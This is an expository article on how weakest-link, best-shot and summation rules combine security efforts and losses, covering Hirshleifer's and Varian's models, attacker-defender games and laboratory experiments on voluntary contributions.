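# Weakest-link, best-shot and summation: how security efforts and losses combine

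## Three ways that efforts and losses combine

The security of a group or system usually depends on many parts, such as the people who look after it, the machines in it and the walls around it. An aggregation rule is a function that combines these parts into one overall result. Writers on the subject mostly use three such rules. Under the weakest-link rule, the overall level of protection is the minimum of the parts' levels, so the system holds only if every part holds. Under the best-shot rule, it is the maximum, so the system holds if any part holds. Under the summation rule, it is the sum of the parts' levels.

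The economist Jack Hirshleifer compared the rules in a 1983 article about how communities provide the things they share. Hal Varian, an economist at Berkeley, later applied them to the reliability of computer systems, and further work added an attacker who chooses where to strike. The rule determines how much an attacker has to achieve. A person or autonomous AI agent trying to bring down a power grid has to defeat only one safeguard if the grid is a weakest-link system, but every safeguard if it is a best-shot system.

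### The rules in symbols

Suppose that n people each put some effort into a common defence. Write x₁ for the first person's effort, x₂ for the second's and so on, and X for the overall level. Then:

- weakest-link: X = min(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- best-shot: X = max(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ)
- summation: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

If three people contribute 2, 5 and 8 units, the overall level is 2 under the weakest-link rule, 8 under the best-shot rule and 15 under summation. One more unit from the person who gives 5 raises the sum to 16 and changes nothing under the other two rules.

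Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with the defence of a city. If the city has one wall and its strength depends on the sum of the builders' efforts, the rule is what Varian calls "total effort". If the wall's height varies and the city's chances depend on the lowest point, the rule is weakest-link. If the city has several walls and only the highest one matters, the rule is best-shot. In each case, a function P converts the overall level of effort into the probability that the system works. For two people with efforts x₁ and x₂, the probability under the weakest-link rule is P(min(x₁, x₂)). P rises with effort, but each further unit helps less than the one before.

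The rule for combining efforts depends on the threat as much as on the town. *The Economics of Information Security* gives the example of a medieval town whose families each guard one stretch of wall. In a siege, the laziest and most cowardly family determines how safe the town is. If single combat decides the outcome, only the town's best knight matters. In a war of attrition, everyone's effort counts.

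Hirshleifer's own name for the aggregation rule was "social composition function". Sandler (2006), in *Hirshleifer's Social Composition Function in Defense Economics*, also uses "aggregator" and "aggregation technology" for the same idea. The three standard rules are not the only possible ones. Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, a short correction to the original article, gives a formula for the cases between summation and weakest-link. Rank the contributions from smallest to largest and give each a weight:

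X = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

If every weight is 1, the rule is summation. If the smallest contribution has weight 1 and all the others have weight 0, it is the weakest-link rule. Weights of 1, ½ and ¼ on the contributions 2, 5 and 8 give 6.5, so the smallest contribution matters most but the others still help. Cornes and Hartley (2007) describe "weaker link" and "better shot" situations, with Hirshleifer's weakest-link and best-shot rules as the extremes.

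### The dykes of Anarchia

In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks retells Hirshleifer's best-known illustration, about a low-lying island called Anarchia that a rise in the sea would destroy. There is no government to build a sea wall, so each resident builds a dyke along their own stretch of coast. Once the water tops the lowest dyke, the whole island floods, so everyone has exactly as much protection as that dyke gives.

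The protection is a public good, which means everyone in the group benefits from it whether or not they helped pay for it. Economists usually add that one person's benefit takes nothing away from another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* uses the example of a streetlight. If Bob pays for one, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting. If Sally pays nothing because Bob's light will serve her anyway, she is free riding. Varian treats the reliability of a computer system as a public good because everyone who depends on the system gains when it works, no matter who did the work. Hirshleifer asked how much people free ride under each rule when contributions are voluntary, and Varian took up the question for systems that several people maintain.

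Brooks raises a good objection to the island example. Suppose a square island has two residents, one on the western half and one on the eastern, each with a coastline two sides long. A western resident who distrusts the neighbour's dyke can enclose the western half by building a third stretch down the middle of the island. This costs half as much again as the sea wall alone, but it keeps the western half dry whatever happens in the east. The eastern resident can also use the middle dyke for free. The two residents can then have different levels of protection, so the weakest-link rule no longer describes their situation. Brooks grants that the rule applies again if the community builds a single dyke around the whole coast, because nobody then gains by raising only their own part of it.

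The objection shows that the weakest-link rule assumes a failure in one part of the system spreads to all the others and no part can seal itself off. A department that can put a firewall between itself and the rest of a company's network is in the same position as the nervous western resident. In some examples, this kind of separation seems impossible. Brooks also lists a chain bridge for which each member of a community maintains one link, and a member whose own link is sound still can't cross the river if another link fails.

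### Efforts, targets and teams of attackers

So far, the efforts being combined have come from several defenders. Each x belongs to a different person, with his or her own costs and reasons to hold back. But the literature uses the same names for two other things, and it is easy to switch between them without noticing.

Kovenock and Roberson (2010), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, combine the outcomes at one defender's many targets. The defender has nobody to free ride on and must decide how to spread resources over the targets, which could be the substations of a power grid. Each target either holds or falls. The defender must hold every target in a weakest-link network but needs to hold only one in a best-shot network. If a target counts as 1 when it holds and 0 when it falls, the network's outcome is again the minimum in the first case and the maximum in the second. The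 summation version gives each target a value and adds up the values of those that hold. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, call this the "linear-count objective". It is the usual scoring in the Colonel Blotto game, in which two players divide limited resources over several simultaneous contests.

A weakest-link system can combine efforts or outcomes, and adding parts lowers the odds of success by itself only when the system combines outcomes. Suppose ten administrators each work hard enough for a 90% chance of success, and reliability depends on the lowest effort among them, as in Varian's weakest-link case. The system then works with probability 0.9, as it would with a hundred administrators. Now suppose one defender has ten targets that must all hold, and each holds independently with probability 0.9. The probability that they all hold is 0.9^10, or about 0.35.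 Kovenock and Roberson (2012), in *Strategic Defense and Attack for Series and Parallel Reliability Systems*, use this product form for a weakest-link network.

*The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests* (Chowdhury and Topolyan, 2016) puts teams on both sides, so the attackers' efforts also have to be combined. In one example, the attackers are the antitrust authorities of several countries and the defenders are firms in a price-fixing cartel. Only one authority needs to find the cartel to solve the problem for all of them, so the strength of the investigation equals the largest effort any authority makes. The cartel's concealment is only as strong as the smallest effort any firm makes, because one firm that gives itself away exposes the rest. Chowdhury and Topolyan call the function that turns members' efforts into a team's effort an "impact function", and they also work out cases in which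 one team's efforts add up. Attackers' efforts add up in this way when, for example, computers jointly flood a website with traffic.

A system can therefore follow one rule in one respect and a different rule in another. For example, a hospital may have twenty servers on a network without internal barriers, so that an intruder on any server can reach all the rest. Its targets then follow the weakest-link rule. But if five technicians share a single queue of repairs and updates, and the state of every server depends on their total hours, its defenders' efforts follow summation. Conversely, twenty clinics may keep separate patient records, so that losses from break-ins add up, while each clinic's security depends on the employee most likely to open a malicious attachment. *The Economics of Information Security* notes that a program's correctness can depend on its most careless programmer, while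 the search for its flaws may depend on the sum of everyone's testing. Calling a system "weakest-link" is not very informative without specifying what the links are.

### Whose best shot?

The names "weakest-link" and "best-shot" can also mislead, because they depend on whose side is being described. If a defender has to hold every target, the attacker has to take only one, so the defender's weakest-link system is a best-shot system for the attacker. Similarly, a hospital with three generators, any of which can carry the full load, has a best-shot power supply, but a saboteur must disable all three. Kovenock and Roberson point out in their 2012 article that a best-shot network is a weakest-link network with the labels of attacker and defender exchanged. Summation stays the same when the roles are exchanged, because the attacker gains whatever value the defender loses and both add up their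 values.

Many authors label the rule separately for each player. Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, analyse a defender who must hold all fronts against an attacker who needs only one, and list both "weakest link" and "best shot" among their keywords. Paarporn and Marden give the defender a "weakest-link objective" and the attacker a "best-shot objective" in the same game. *Networked Multi-Resource Defense Capabilities in a General Lotto Game* (2026) applies the labels to strategies, and its "best-shot attacker strategy" puts all the attacker's effort into a single type of attack, picked at random. Chowdhury and Topolyan treat intelligence agencies that hunt for a terrorist group as best-shot attackers, and note that the same agencies become weakest-link defenders when the terrorists attack.

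All of this is correct but can be confusing, and naming every system from the defender's side avoids the confusion. A system in which one breach is enough to defeat the defender is then always a weakest-link system, even in models where the attacker is called the best-shot player. A best-shot system is always one in which the defender survives as long as any one part survives.

### Equilibrium and the two contest rules

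Work on contributions and on attacks predicts behaviour by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which nobody gains by changing only their own. In a weakest-link example that Brooks reproduces from a textbook by Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer, two people can each contribute at a cost of 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both contribute. If both contribute, each is better off by 1 and would lose that gain by stopping. If neither does, a person who started contributing alone would pay 1 and get nothing back. Both situations are therefore equilibria, although both people prefer the first.

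The example also has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are plans to choose at random with set probabilities. If each person contributes half the time, the other can expect a benefit of 1 from contributing, which equals the cost, and so has no reason to prefer either choice. Randomizing is a natural choice when there is an attacker. A guard who always stands at the north gate leaves the south gate unguarded against a thief, and does better to choose a gate by coin toss each night. More generally, Paarporn and Marden point out that an adversary who can anticipate a fixed allocation can exploit it. With several targets, a mixed strategy also has to specify how spending at one target is related to spending at another. A defender might draw one random amount and spend that amount on each target, or draw a separate amount for each.

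Models with an attacker need one more ingredient, a contest rule, which says how spending by the two sides decides a single target. Under the lottery rule the odds follow the shares spent. A defender who spends 3 against an attacker's 1 holds the target with probability ¾. Under the auction rule the higher spender wins for certain, so the same defender holds the target every time. One formula covers both. If the defender spends d and the attacker spends a, the target holds with probability

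dᵐ / (dᵐ + aᵐ)

where m measures how little luck is involved. Setting m to 1 gives the lottery rule. With m at 2, the defender in the example holds the target nine times in ten, and as m grows without limit the formula approaches the auction rule. Ties need a convention of their own, and in Kovenock and Roberson's 2010 model they go to the defender.

Under the lottery rule, even a small amount of spending gives some chance of success, while under the auction rule, an attacker who spends slightly less than the defender wastes the money. Models also differ in whether money has any use outside the game. In Paarporn and Marden's model, players have fixed budgets with no other use. In Kovenock and Roberson's 2010 model, each unit of force a player uses reduces that player's payoff, so the attacker can choose not to attack.

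## Voluntary contributions under each rule: Hirshleifer's theory and its tests

Hirshleifer's 1983 article examines how much people voluntarily contribute to something they share, in a setting with no attacker. Economists had usually assumed the summation rule, under which people contribute too little in total. Hirshleifer argued that the shortfall is much smaller under the weakest-link rule and larger under the best-shot rule. Laboratory experiments support the best-shot prediction fairly well. The weakest-link prediction depends on people settling on the best of many possible equilibria, which they often fail to do in experiments.

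### Deriving the three results

A small example is enough to derive all three results. It is a special case of a standard model from Bergstrom, Blume and Varian (1986), which *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) extends to other aggregation rules. Each resident of an island has 60 units of money and can spend any part of it on protection, at a price of 1 per unit. A resident's score is the money he keeps multiplied by the overall level of protection, X. Someone who keeps 40 when X is 20 scores 800.

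Under summation, a resident who contributes x while the others contribute y in total scores (60 − x)(x + y). His score is highest when the money he keeps, 60 − x, equals total protection, x + y. Two residents therefore contribute 20 each, keep 40 each and enjoy protection of 40. Contributing 30 each would raise both their scores from 1,600 to 1,800, but neither will raise his contribution alone. Ten residents contribute about 5.5 each, for a total of 54.5, although the best common contribution is still 30 and would give them protection of 300. Each resident pays the whole cost of his own contribution and ignores its benefit to the others, so the shortfall grows with the number of others.

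Now suppose that protection equals the lowest contribution, and that everyone contributes 10. Each resident scores 50 × 10 = 500. A resident who adds one unit alone scores 490, because protection stays at 10, and one who cuts a unit scores 459, because protection falls to 9, so nobody gains by changing their contribution alone. The same reasoning holds at any common level up to 30, but not above it. At a common level of 35, for example, a resident who cuts back to 34 goes from 875 to 884. The equilibria therefore run from 0 to 30. Everyone prefers 30, which is also the best the group can do, whatever its size. Cornes and Hartley prove more generally that any common level is an equilibrium as long as no member would want a lower one when the others match.

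Under the best-shot rule, one resident builds protection of 30 and scores 900, while the others contribute nothing and score 1,800 each. If the group instead collected 30 from every member and gave it all to one builder, a group of two would have protection of 60 and a group of ten would have 300, compared with 30 for either group without pooling.

| Rule | Two residents: voluntary level | Two residents: best level | Ten residents: voluntary level | Ten residents: best level |
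|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summation | 40 | 60 | 54.5 | 300 |
| Weakest-link (highest equilibrium) | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Best-shot | 30 | 60 | 30 | 300 |

Voluntary contributions under summation reach 67% of the best level for two residents and 18% for ten. Under best-shot the figures are 50% and 10%. Contributions are closer to the best level under summation because a neighbour's contribution makes a resident better off, much as a gift of money would, and he puts part of the gain back into protection. Under best-shot, a resident gains nothing from a neighbour's contribution that is smaller than his own.

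Under best-shot, any second contribution would be wasted, so efficiency requires a single provider, preferably the one with the lowest costs. But someone with higher costs may end up providing instead. Suppose one of the two residents has to pay 1.5 for each unit. If that resident builds, protection is only 20. The lower-cost resident then scores 1,200 by building nothing and 900 by building up to 30, and so builds nothing. Cornes and Hartley show that payments between members can sometimes settle who provides and leave everyone better off.

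### Residents who want different amounts

The weakest-link rule looks better when residents are identical, as they have been so far. If one of two residents has 40 units of money and the other has 60, the poorer one wants a dyke of at most 20 and the richer one wants up to 30. A reaction curve shows a person's best contribution for each contribution the other might make. The poorer resident's curve follows the line of equal contributions up to 20 and then stays at 20, however much the neighbour contributes. The richer resident's curve follows the same line up to 30. The two curves overlap from 0 to 20, and Hirshleifer places the equilibrium at the top of the overlap.

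The 1985 correction changed the shape of these indifference curves, which join outcomes that a person likes equally well. The original figure showed them as curved, but they should have been straight, because extra height on the neighbour's dyke makes no difference to a resident as long as his own is the lower one. Hirshleifer noted that the faulty figure was closer to the rules that lie between summation and weakest-link. The location of the equilibrium did not change.

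Between 20 and 30, one resident can gain only at the other's expense. The efficient height is 25. At that height, the richer resident would pay 1.4 for another unit on his own dyke and the poorer one would pay 0.6, which together just cover the two units of cost. Voluntary building reaches 80% of the efficient level. Under summation, the same two people would reach 67% of it (33 out of 50).

The advantage can disappear when one member wants much less protection than the rest. Suppose nine residents have 60 units each and the tenth has 10. The tenth will not build above 5, so the island gets 5 at most. If the others could pay for part of the tenth dyke, the efficient height would be 27.5. The voluntary level is 18% of that, slightly worse than the 20% the same ten people would reach under summation. Brooks describes a more extreme case, where one resident values protection at less than the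 cost of the lowest dyke. That resident builds nothing, so the neighbour has no reason to build along the coast either. Hirshleifer's claim that the weakest-link rule moderates underprovision therefore depends on members wanting roughly similar amounts, or on the better-off being able to help the rest.

### Duty in a disaster

Hirshleifer used the weakest-link rule to explain why people are often unusually unselfish in disasters. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty, anyone who shirks risks destroying the community he depends on. Even a selfish person then has a reason to do his part, so the explanation doesn't require people to become kinder in a disaster.

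Hirshleifer's explanation fits some kinds of disaster work better than others. It applies to the only person watching a stretch of dyke at night. Filling sandbags or digging through rubble looks more like summation, because someone else can take over, and the same theory then predicts free riding. The explanation also requires people to believe that the others are at their posts. If the next watchman has already run away, a self-interested person would run too. A full account of generosity in disasters would probably have to include sympathy as well as the aggregation rule.

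### Rules between the extremes

Few real cases fit the minimum or the maximum exactly. If the land is uneven, for instance, the second-lowest dyke may still hold back some water. Hirshleifer's formula, which weights contributions by rank, covers such cases. In *The Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (1984), he turned to rules whose weights decrease from the smallest contribution to the largest. A simple way to build such a rule is to make each weight a fixed fraction of the one before. The table applies this to contributions of 2, 5 and 8. In the middle column the smallest contribution has full weight, and in the last column the order is reversed.

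| Each weight as a fraction of the one before | Total with full weight on the smallest | Total with full weight on the largest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 0.8 | 11.1 | 13.3 |
| 0.5 | 6.5 | 11 |
| 0.2 | 3.3 | 9.1 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 |

The top row shows summation, and the bottom row shows the two extremes. At a fraction of 0.2, one more unit from the person who gives 2 adds 1 to the middle column's total, while one more from the person who gives 8 adds 0.04.

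Cornes and Hartley use a smooth formula instead, known as the CES form, for "constant elasticity of substitution". With equal weights and three contributors it is

X = [(x₁^ρ + x₂^ρ + x₃^ρ) / 3]^(1/ρ)

where ρ governs how easily one person's effort can replace another's. With ρ at 1, the formula gives the average, which is 5 for contributions of 2, 5 and 8 and leads to the same behaviour as a sum. With ρ at −1 it gives 3.6 and at −20 it gives 2.1, close to the minimum. In the other direction, it gives 5.6 at 2 and 7.2 at 10, on the way to the maximum of 8. Below 1, Cornes and Hartley prove that there is exactly one equilibrium, provided that people want more of both money and protection as they grow richer. Above 1 there are usually several. When ρ is negative, other people's contributions also make one's own more productive, and this may outweigh the temptation to let them do the work.

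Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, call a good "weaker-link" if the smallest contribution has the largest marginal effect and "better-shot" if the largest contribution does. Their weaker-link examples include pest control and the precautions that networked computer users take against viruses. The polio vaccines are an example of a better-shot good because Salk's and Sabin's were both useful, so the second-best effort was not wasted.

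In their first numerical case, two countries can each contribute 0, 1 or 2 units, at a cost of 2 per unit. If one contributes a single unit and the other nothing, each receives a benefit of 2. A unit from the other country would raise that benefit to 4, but a second unit from the contributor would raise it only to 3. The game has seven equilibria. In three of them, which are also equilibria under the weakest-link rule, both countries contribute the same amount (0, 1 or 2 units). In the other four, one country contributes one unit more than the other.

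Arce and Sandler then raise three of the benefits slightly. A lone unit is now worth 3 instead of 2, so a matching unit from the other country adds only 1 instead of 2. The benefits when one country contributes 2 units and the other contributes 0 or 1 rise by 0.5 each. The matching equilibria all disappear, and in those that remain one country contributes a single unit and the other nothing, so a fairly small benefit from acting alone is enough to bring free riding back. The contributor has a net gain of 1 and the other country 3, although both would gain 4 if each contributed 2.

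Better-shot goods do not always lead to complete free riding, as the best-shot rule does. Arce and Sandler's example has equilibria in which one country contributes 2 units and the other contributes 1. The larger contributor is better off, and the smaller one no worse off, than when the smaller one contributes nothing. The countries still have to decide who contributes more. Arce and Sandler recommend a shared signal for such problems, such as a treaty body might send. In their second weaker-link game, if two countries must each choose between 0 and 1 units and they randomize separately, both contribute nothing a quarter of the time and each gains 1.5 on average. A public coin toss to pick the contributor raises the average to 2.

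### Free riding in the laboratory

Harrison and Hirshleifer ran the first direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods* (1987; journal version 1989). Pairs of subjects played under all three rules, either sequentially, with one player seeing the other's contribution before responding, or by sealed bid, with both choosing at the same time. The results from sequential play strongly confirmed the predictions for all three rules, including the least free riding under weakest-link and the most under best-shot. With sealed bids, subjects got only partway to the theoretical ideal. This is a substantial qualification because people who protect a shared system often act without seeing what the others have done.

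Later work shows more clearly what happens under best-shot. In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) had 126 students each play one of three games for 14 rounds, with changing partners. Two used summation, one with simultaneous choices and one with sequential choices, and the third used best-shot with sequential choices. Each unit cost ten cents. Acting alone, the first player would buy 9 units and the second would buy 8. If both care only about money, the first player should buy all 9 in the simultaneous game. In the two sequential games, the first player should buy nothing and leave the second to buy 8, which earns the first $1.14 and the second $0.35.

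Over the last five rounds, 61% of best-shot pairs reached exactly the predicted outcome, compared with 17% in the sequential summation game and 1% in the simultaneous one. Players in the summation games tended to share the cost, and in the simultaneous game their average contributions were nearly identical. The level of the public good hardly differed, at 7.3 units for best-shot and 6.6 and 7.2 for the two summation games. Andreoni and colleagues had chosen payoffs that made the predicted levels almost the same, so the experiment is mainly evidence about who contributes.

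Earlier work by Prasnikar and Roth suggests one reason why people shared under summation but free rode under best-shot. A first player who gives something in a best-shot game only encourages the second to give less, and so learns to stop. But Andreoni and colleagues point out that this incentive exists in all three of their games. They argue instead that people abandon the selfish outcome when it is unequal and an alternative would be both more equal and better for the person losing out. Summation offers many such alternatives, but in the best-shot game a first player who buys one or two units saves the second nothing, because the second still has to buy all 8 to have 8. If the first buys three or more, the second's best reply is to buy none, so in both cases one player pays for the whole amount provided.

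Croson, Fatas and colleagues (2015) noted in *Excludability* that the best-shot evidence had long come from pairs playing in sequence, and they put students into teams of four who chose simultaneously. Each student kept whatever they did not contribute and received twice the team's output, which was the average, the minimum or the maximum of the contributions, depending on the game. In the average game, a unit of contribution returns only half a unit to its contributor. In the maximum game, it returns two units to a sole provider, so one person has a strong reason to contribute everything and the other three have none. The four must work out without talking who that person will be.

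### Choosing among the weakest-link equilibria

Hirshleifer's favorable result for the weakest-link rule concerns the highest equilibrium, but the lower ones are just as stable. In the textbook game from the previous section, two people can each pay 1 to contribute, and each receives 2 if both do. Hirshleifer and Hirshleifer call it "sensible" for both to contribute. They argue that because the players' choices match in every equilibrium, it is plausible that they will match at the better one.

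The argument is strongest when people move in turn. In the 60-unit example, suppose the second resident sees the first build a dyke of 30. The second will match it, because matching scores 900 and building lower scores less. The first resident can foresee this and has no reason to start lower. The same reasoning applies with more residents, working back from the last to the first. Under summation, by contrast, the first mover can free ride. The first of two residents contributes nothing, the second contributes 30, and total protection falls from 40 to 30. This helps explain why Harrison and Hirshleifer's sequential players came so close to the theory.

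When people choose at the same time, each must decide whether to contribute without knowing what the others will do. In an n-person version of the textbook game, each contributor pays 1 and receives 2 only if everyone contributes. Contributing is then worthwhile only if the chance that all the others will contribute is at least one half. With two people, each needs to think the other is at least 50% likely to contribute. With ten, a person who regards the others' choices as independent must give each of the other nine a 93% chance of contributing, and with a hundred, each of the others must have a 99.3% chance. People may therefore hold back even when they all agree on which outcome is best, because they are unsure what someone else believes.

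Cornes and Hartley observe that the evidence has not supported the idea that people pick the equilibrium that is best for all. In the classic study, published in 1990, Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran experiments on games in which the lowest effort in the group determines the result. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, cite it among studies in which larger groups coordinate no better than small ones, and usually worse. They write that larger groups' difficulty is clear in weakest-link games in particular. A larger group therefore makes the best weakest-link equilibrium harder to reach, although it does not lower that equilibrium.

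In theory, Hirshleifer's prediction may also be too hopeful for a group whose members can make up for one another even slightly. Cornes and Hartley treat the weakest-link rule as the limit of CES rules with ever lower values of ρ. Each of these rules has a single equilibrium, and as ρ falls, these equilibria approach a weakest-link equilibrium that is usually not the best one. In the 60-unit example, under every CES rule with equal weights and ρ below 1, residents contribute 20 each in a group of two and about 5.5 each in a group of ten, the same as under summation. When everyone gives the same amount, one person's extra unit raises a smooth CES average by only 1/n of a unit, however closely the rule approximates the minimum, so the level of 30 is an equilibrium only if the minimum is exact.

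### Pledges and uncertain thresholds

Carlsson and colleagues tested how weakest-link and summation groups cope when they do not know how much protection is enough. They put 580 students in Vienna into groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to 20 tokens, at a cost of €0.10 each for the first ten and €0.50 each for the rest. Each contributed token returned €0.05 to every group member. If the group missed a threshold, each member lost €15.

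Under the weakest-link rule, each member had to contribute at least the threshold amount. This was known to be 15 tokens in one version, and was set at random between 14 and 16 or between 10 and 20 in the others. Under summation, the group's total had to reach a threshold ten times as high. A member who contributed 15 tokens paid €3.50 to help avoid the loss of €15. Before the round shown in the table below, members sent each other non-binding pledges. The table gives the average chances of reaching the threshold.

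| Rule | Known threshold | Narrow range | Wide range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest-link | 90% | 46% | 15% |
| Summation | 60% | 74% | 50% |

With a known threshold, the weakest-link groups did better than the summation groups, as Hirshleifer's theory would suggest. Each subject knew to contribute 15, and 99% contributed at least that much. With a wide range of possible thresholds, the weakest-link groups nearly always failed. The differences among the three summation percentages could be due to chance.

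This is almost the reverse of what the equilibria suggest. With a wide range, the only symmetric equilibrium under summation is for everyone to contribute nothing, because each person can shift the odds only a little. Under weakest-link, any common contribution from 10 to 20 is an equilibrium, since a member who drops below the others lowers the odds for the whole group. But average contributions hardly changed with uncertainty under either rule. The trouble in the weakest-link groups came from a few low contributors, whose shortfall others could have made up under summation. When the range was wide, 5% of members in the weakest-link groups contributed nothing. At that rate, a group of ten has only a 60% chance of containing no such person, and four of the ten groups had a member whose contribution was too low for any possible threshold.

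The summation result is less reliable than the weakest-link one. In earlier experiments with a similar design, Barrett and Dannenberg found that uncertainty cut the success rate of summation groups from 80% to 7%. Their subjects had played practice rounds and often broke their pledges, while the subjects in Vienna mostly kept theirs. Carlsson and colleagues do not know whether this explains the different results. Each version had eight to ten groups, so moderate effects would be hard to detect.

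Pledges helped under both rules. All subjects first played a round without communication, and only 30% of groups under each rule reached a known threshold. Pledges raised this to 90% for weakest-link and 60% for summation. When the threshold was uncertain over a wide range, pledges raised the weakest-link groups' chances of reaching it from 2% to only 15%. Communication seems to work best when there is an obvious number to agree on. Other experiments reviewed by Carlsson and colleagues suggest that it may also help less in larger groups.

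### Removing or helping the lowest contributor

A group might instead exclude its weakest member. Croson and colleagues tested this in their four-person teams by denying the lowest contributor a share of the team's output. When output depended on the average or the maximum, contributions rose almost at once to the full amount. Under the maximum rule, the extra contributions were largely wasted. If all four members contribute everything, each ends up with twice the original sum, but if only one does, that person still gets twice the sum and the others get three times.

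Exclusion did much less for teams whose output depended on the minimum. The excluded member's low contribution still set the output for everyone else, and some of the top contributors soon cut back, so the team stayed at a low level. Contributions rose strongly only when the excluded member's share went to the others. Croson and colleagues describe an experiment by Riedl and colleagues that let people choose their partners in a weakest-link game. High contributors left out low ones from later rounds, the low contributors learned to give more, and the gains were large. The crucial difference is that a person left out of such a group no longer sets its minimum. A community usually can't exclude someone in this way if that person's stretch of coast is still part of the island.

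A member may also contribute little for an innocent reason, such as high costs that the others cannot observe. The resident with 60 units, for example, may think his neighbour equally likely to be in the same position or to have costs so high that he never builds above 10. A dyke higher than 10 is useful only in the first case, so the resident's best choice falls from 30 to 25. If the neighbour has low costs and has reasoned in the same way, both build to 25 although they would have preferred 30. If he has high costs, 15 units of the resident's dyke are wasted. Barbieri and Malueg analyse costs of this kind in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information* and show that several equilibria exist even when the members have identical prospects beforehand, and that even the best of these is inefficient.

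Barbieri and Malueg (2019) examine two remedies in *On the voluntary provision of “weakest‐link” public goods*. One is for members to tell each other their costs before they build. In the example, the neighbour has no reason to lie, so the resident can choose 30 or 10 as appropriate. But talking may not help if the available messages are too crude to convey the cost differences that matter.

The other remedy is to give the high-cost member better technology. When one member's costs tend to fall, everyone benefits in the best equilibrium, so even a selfish resident may want to pay for a neighbour's equipment. If the resident in the example knew that the neighbour had high costs, he would build to 10 and score 500. He would be willing to spend up to about 15 of his 60 units to make the neighbour a low-cost builder who matched his dyke. Barbieri and Malueg give examples in which such help is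 futile because the distribution of costs fails a technical regularity condition. They also find that making members more alike can lower their payoffs.

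## System reliability when several people share the work: Varian's model

Hirshleifer's islanders decide how much of their money to spend on protection. Varian was thinking of programmers and system administrators, whose effort changes the odds that a computer system works. In his model, agent i receives a value vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. With two agents, the expected payoff to agent i is

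P(F(x₁, x₂))vᵢ − cᵢxᵢ

where F is the aggregation rule and P, as before, gives the probability that the system works. Much depends on each agent's benefit-cost ratio, which is vᵢ divided by cᵢ. Free riding is more extreme here than on the island, because under summation one agent usually does all the work.

Suppose two companies rely on the same server. A working server is worth 10 to the smaller company and 20 to the larger, and each pays 1 per unit of effort. Let P(x) = 1 − e^(−x), so one unit of effort gives a 63% chance that the server works, two units give 86% and three give 95%.

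A company that looks after the server alone adds effort until a little more would cost as much as it brings in. The gain per unit of extra effort is v times the slope of P, which here is e^(−x), the same as the chance that the server fails. The company therefore stops when the chance of failure falls to c/v, the inverse of its benefit-cost ratio. The smaller company stops at a 10% chance of failure, after ln 10 (about 2.3) units of effort, and the larger one at 5%, after about 3.0 units.

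### Who does the work

Under summation, the larger company wants a total of 3.0 units and makes up any shortfall. At that total, the smaller company values further effort at only 10 × 0.05 = 0.5 per unit, half of what it costs, so it cuts back until it contributes nothing. The larger company then supplies all 3.0 units, and the server is 95% reliable. Varian shows that, in general, the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio determines how reliable the system is, and everyone else free rides.

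The two companies' combined payoff is highest when the chance of failure is 1/30, because the server is worth 30 to them together. This requires 3.4 units of effort and gives 96.7% reliability. The larger company stops earlier because it ignores the other's losses. This lowers the combined payoff only from 25.6 to 25.5, but the difference grows with the number of companies. *Closing the Price of Anarchy Gap in the Interdependent Security Game* (Naghizadeh and Liu, 2013) measures it by the "price of anarchy", which is the total cost of losses and effort in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. For the two companies it is 1.02. For ten companies that each value the server at 20 it would be about 2.1, and for a hundred about 12, because whoever does the work still stops at a 5% chance of failure.

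The wrong agent may also end up doing the work. Efficiency requires the agent with the lowest cost to do it, but in equilibrium the agent with the highest benefit-cost ratio does it. If the smaller company's cost fell to 0.8 per unit, its ratio would be 12.5, below the larger company's 20. The larger company would still do all the work, although the smaller one could do it for a fifth less.

Free riding is less complete on the island because a neighbour's contribution leaves a resident with more to spend on protection. Varian's payoff omits this income effect, which he considers secondary for computer systems. He also assumes that every unit of effort costs the same. Azouvi and Hicks, in *Decentralisation Conscious Players And System Reliability*, point out that this assumption leaves out fixed costs and more complex cost patterns, though it suits an expense such as electricity at a fixed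 price per kilowatt-hour. If x units of effort instead cost x²/2, so that each unit costs more than the last, the larger company contributes 1.7 units and the smaller one 0.8.

The companies would also share the work if each benefited sufficiently more from its own effort than from the other's. Naghizadeh and Liu (2016), in *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, extend the summation model to networks in which an agent's protection is its own effort plus a weighted sum of its neighbours' efforts. If each company's effort counts half as much for the other as for itself, the smaller company contributes 1.1 units and the larger one 2.5. The smaller company stops contributing only when the weight reaches about 0.77. They also derive an exact condition for the equilibrium to be unique whatever the agents' costs and benefits. For two agents who help each other, the product of the two weights must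 be less than 1. In Varian's model both weights are 1, so two agents with the same benefit-cost ratio can divide the work in any way.

Under weakest-link, there is again a range of equilibria, from 0 to 2.3 units of effort each. The agent with the lowest benefit-cost ratio now sets the top of that range. Varian treats the highest equilibrium, which gives 90% reliability, as the likely outcome, although people in the experiments described earlier often settled for less.

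An extra unit of protection costs 2 under weakest-link because both companies have to provide it. The pair's combined payoff is highest when the chance of failure is 2/30, which takes 2.7 units of effort from each company and gives 93.3% reliability. A perfectly coordinated weakest-link system is therefore less reliable than a perfectly coordinated summation system, and Varian shows that this is always so in his model. Moving from 2.3 to 2.7 units each would raise the larger company's payoff from 15.70 to 15.96 and lower the smaller one's from 6.70 to 6.63, so the larger company could compensate the smaller one and still be better off.

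### Two equilibria under best-shot

Varian treats best-shot as equivalent to summation, with the agent who has the highest benefit-cost ratio doing all the work. Under both rules, the best outcome is for one company to provide 3.4 units, but the equilibria can differ.

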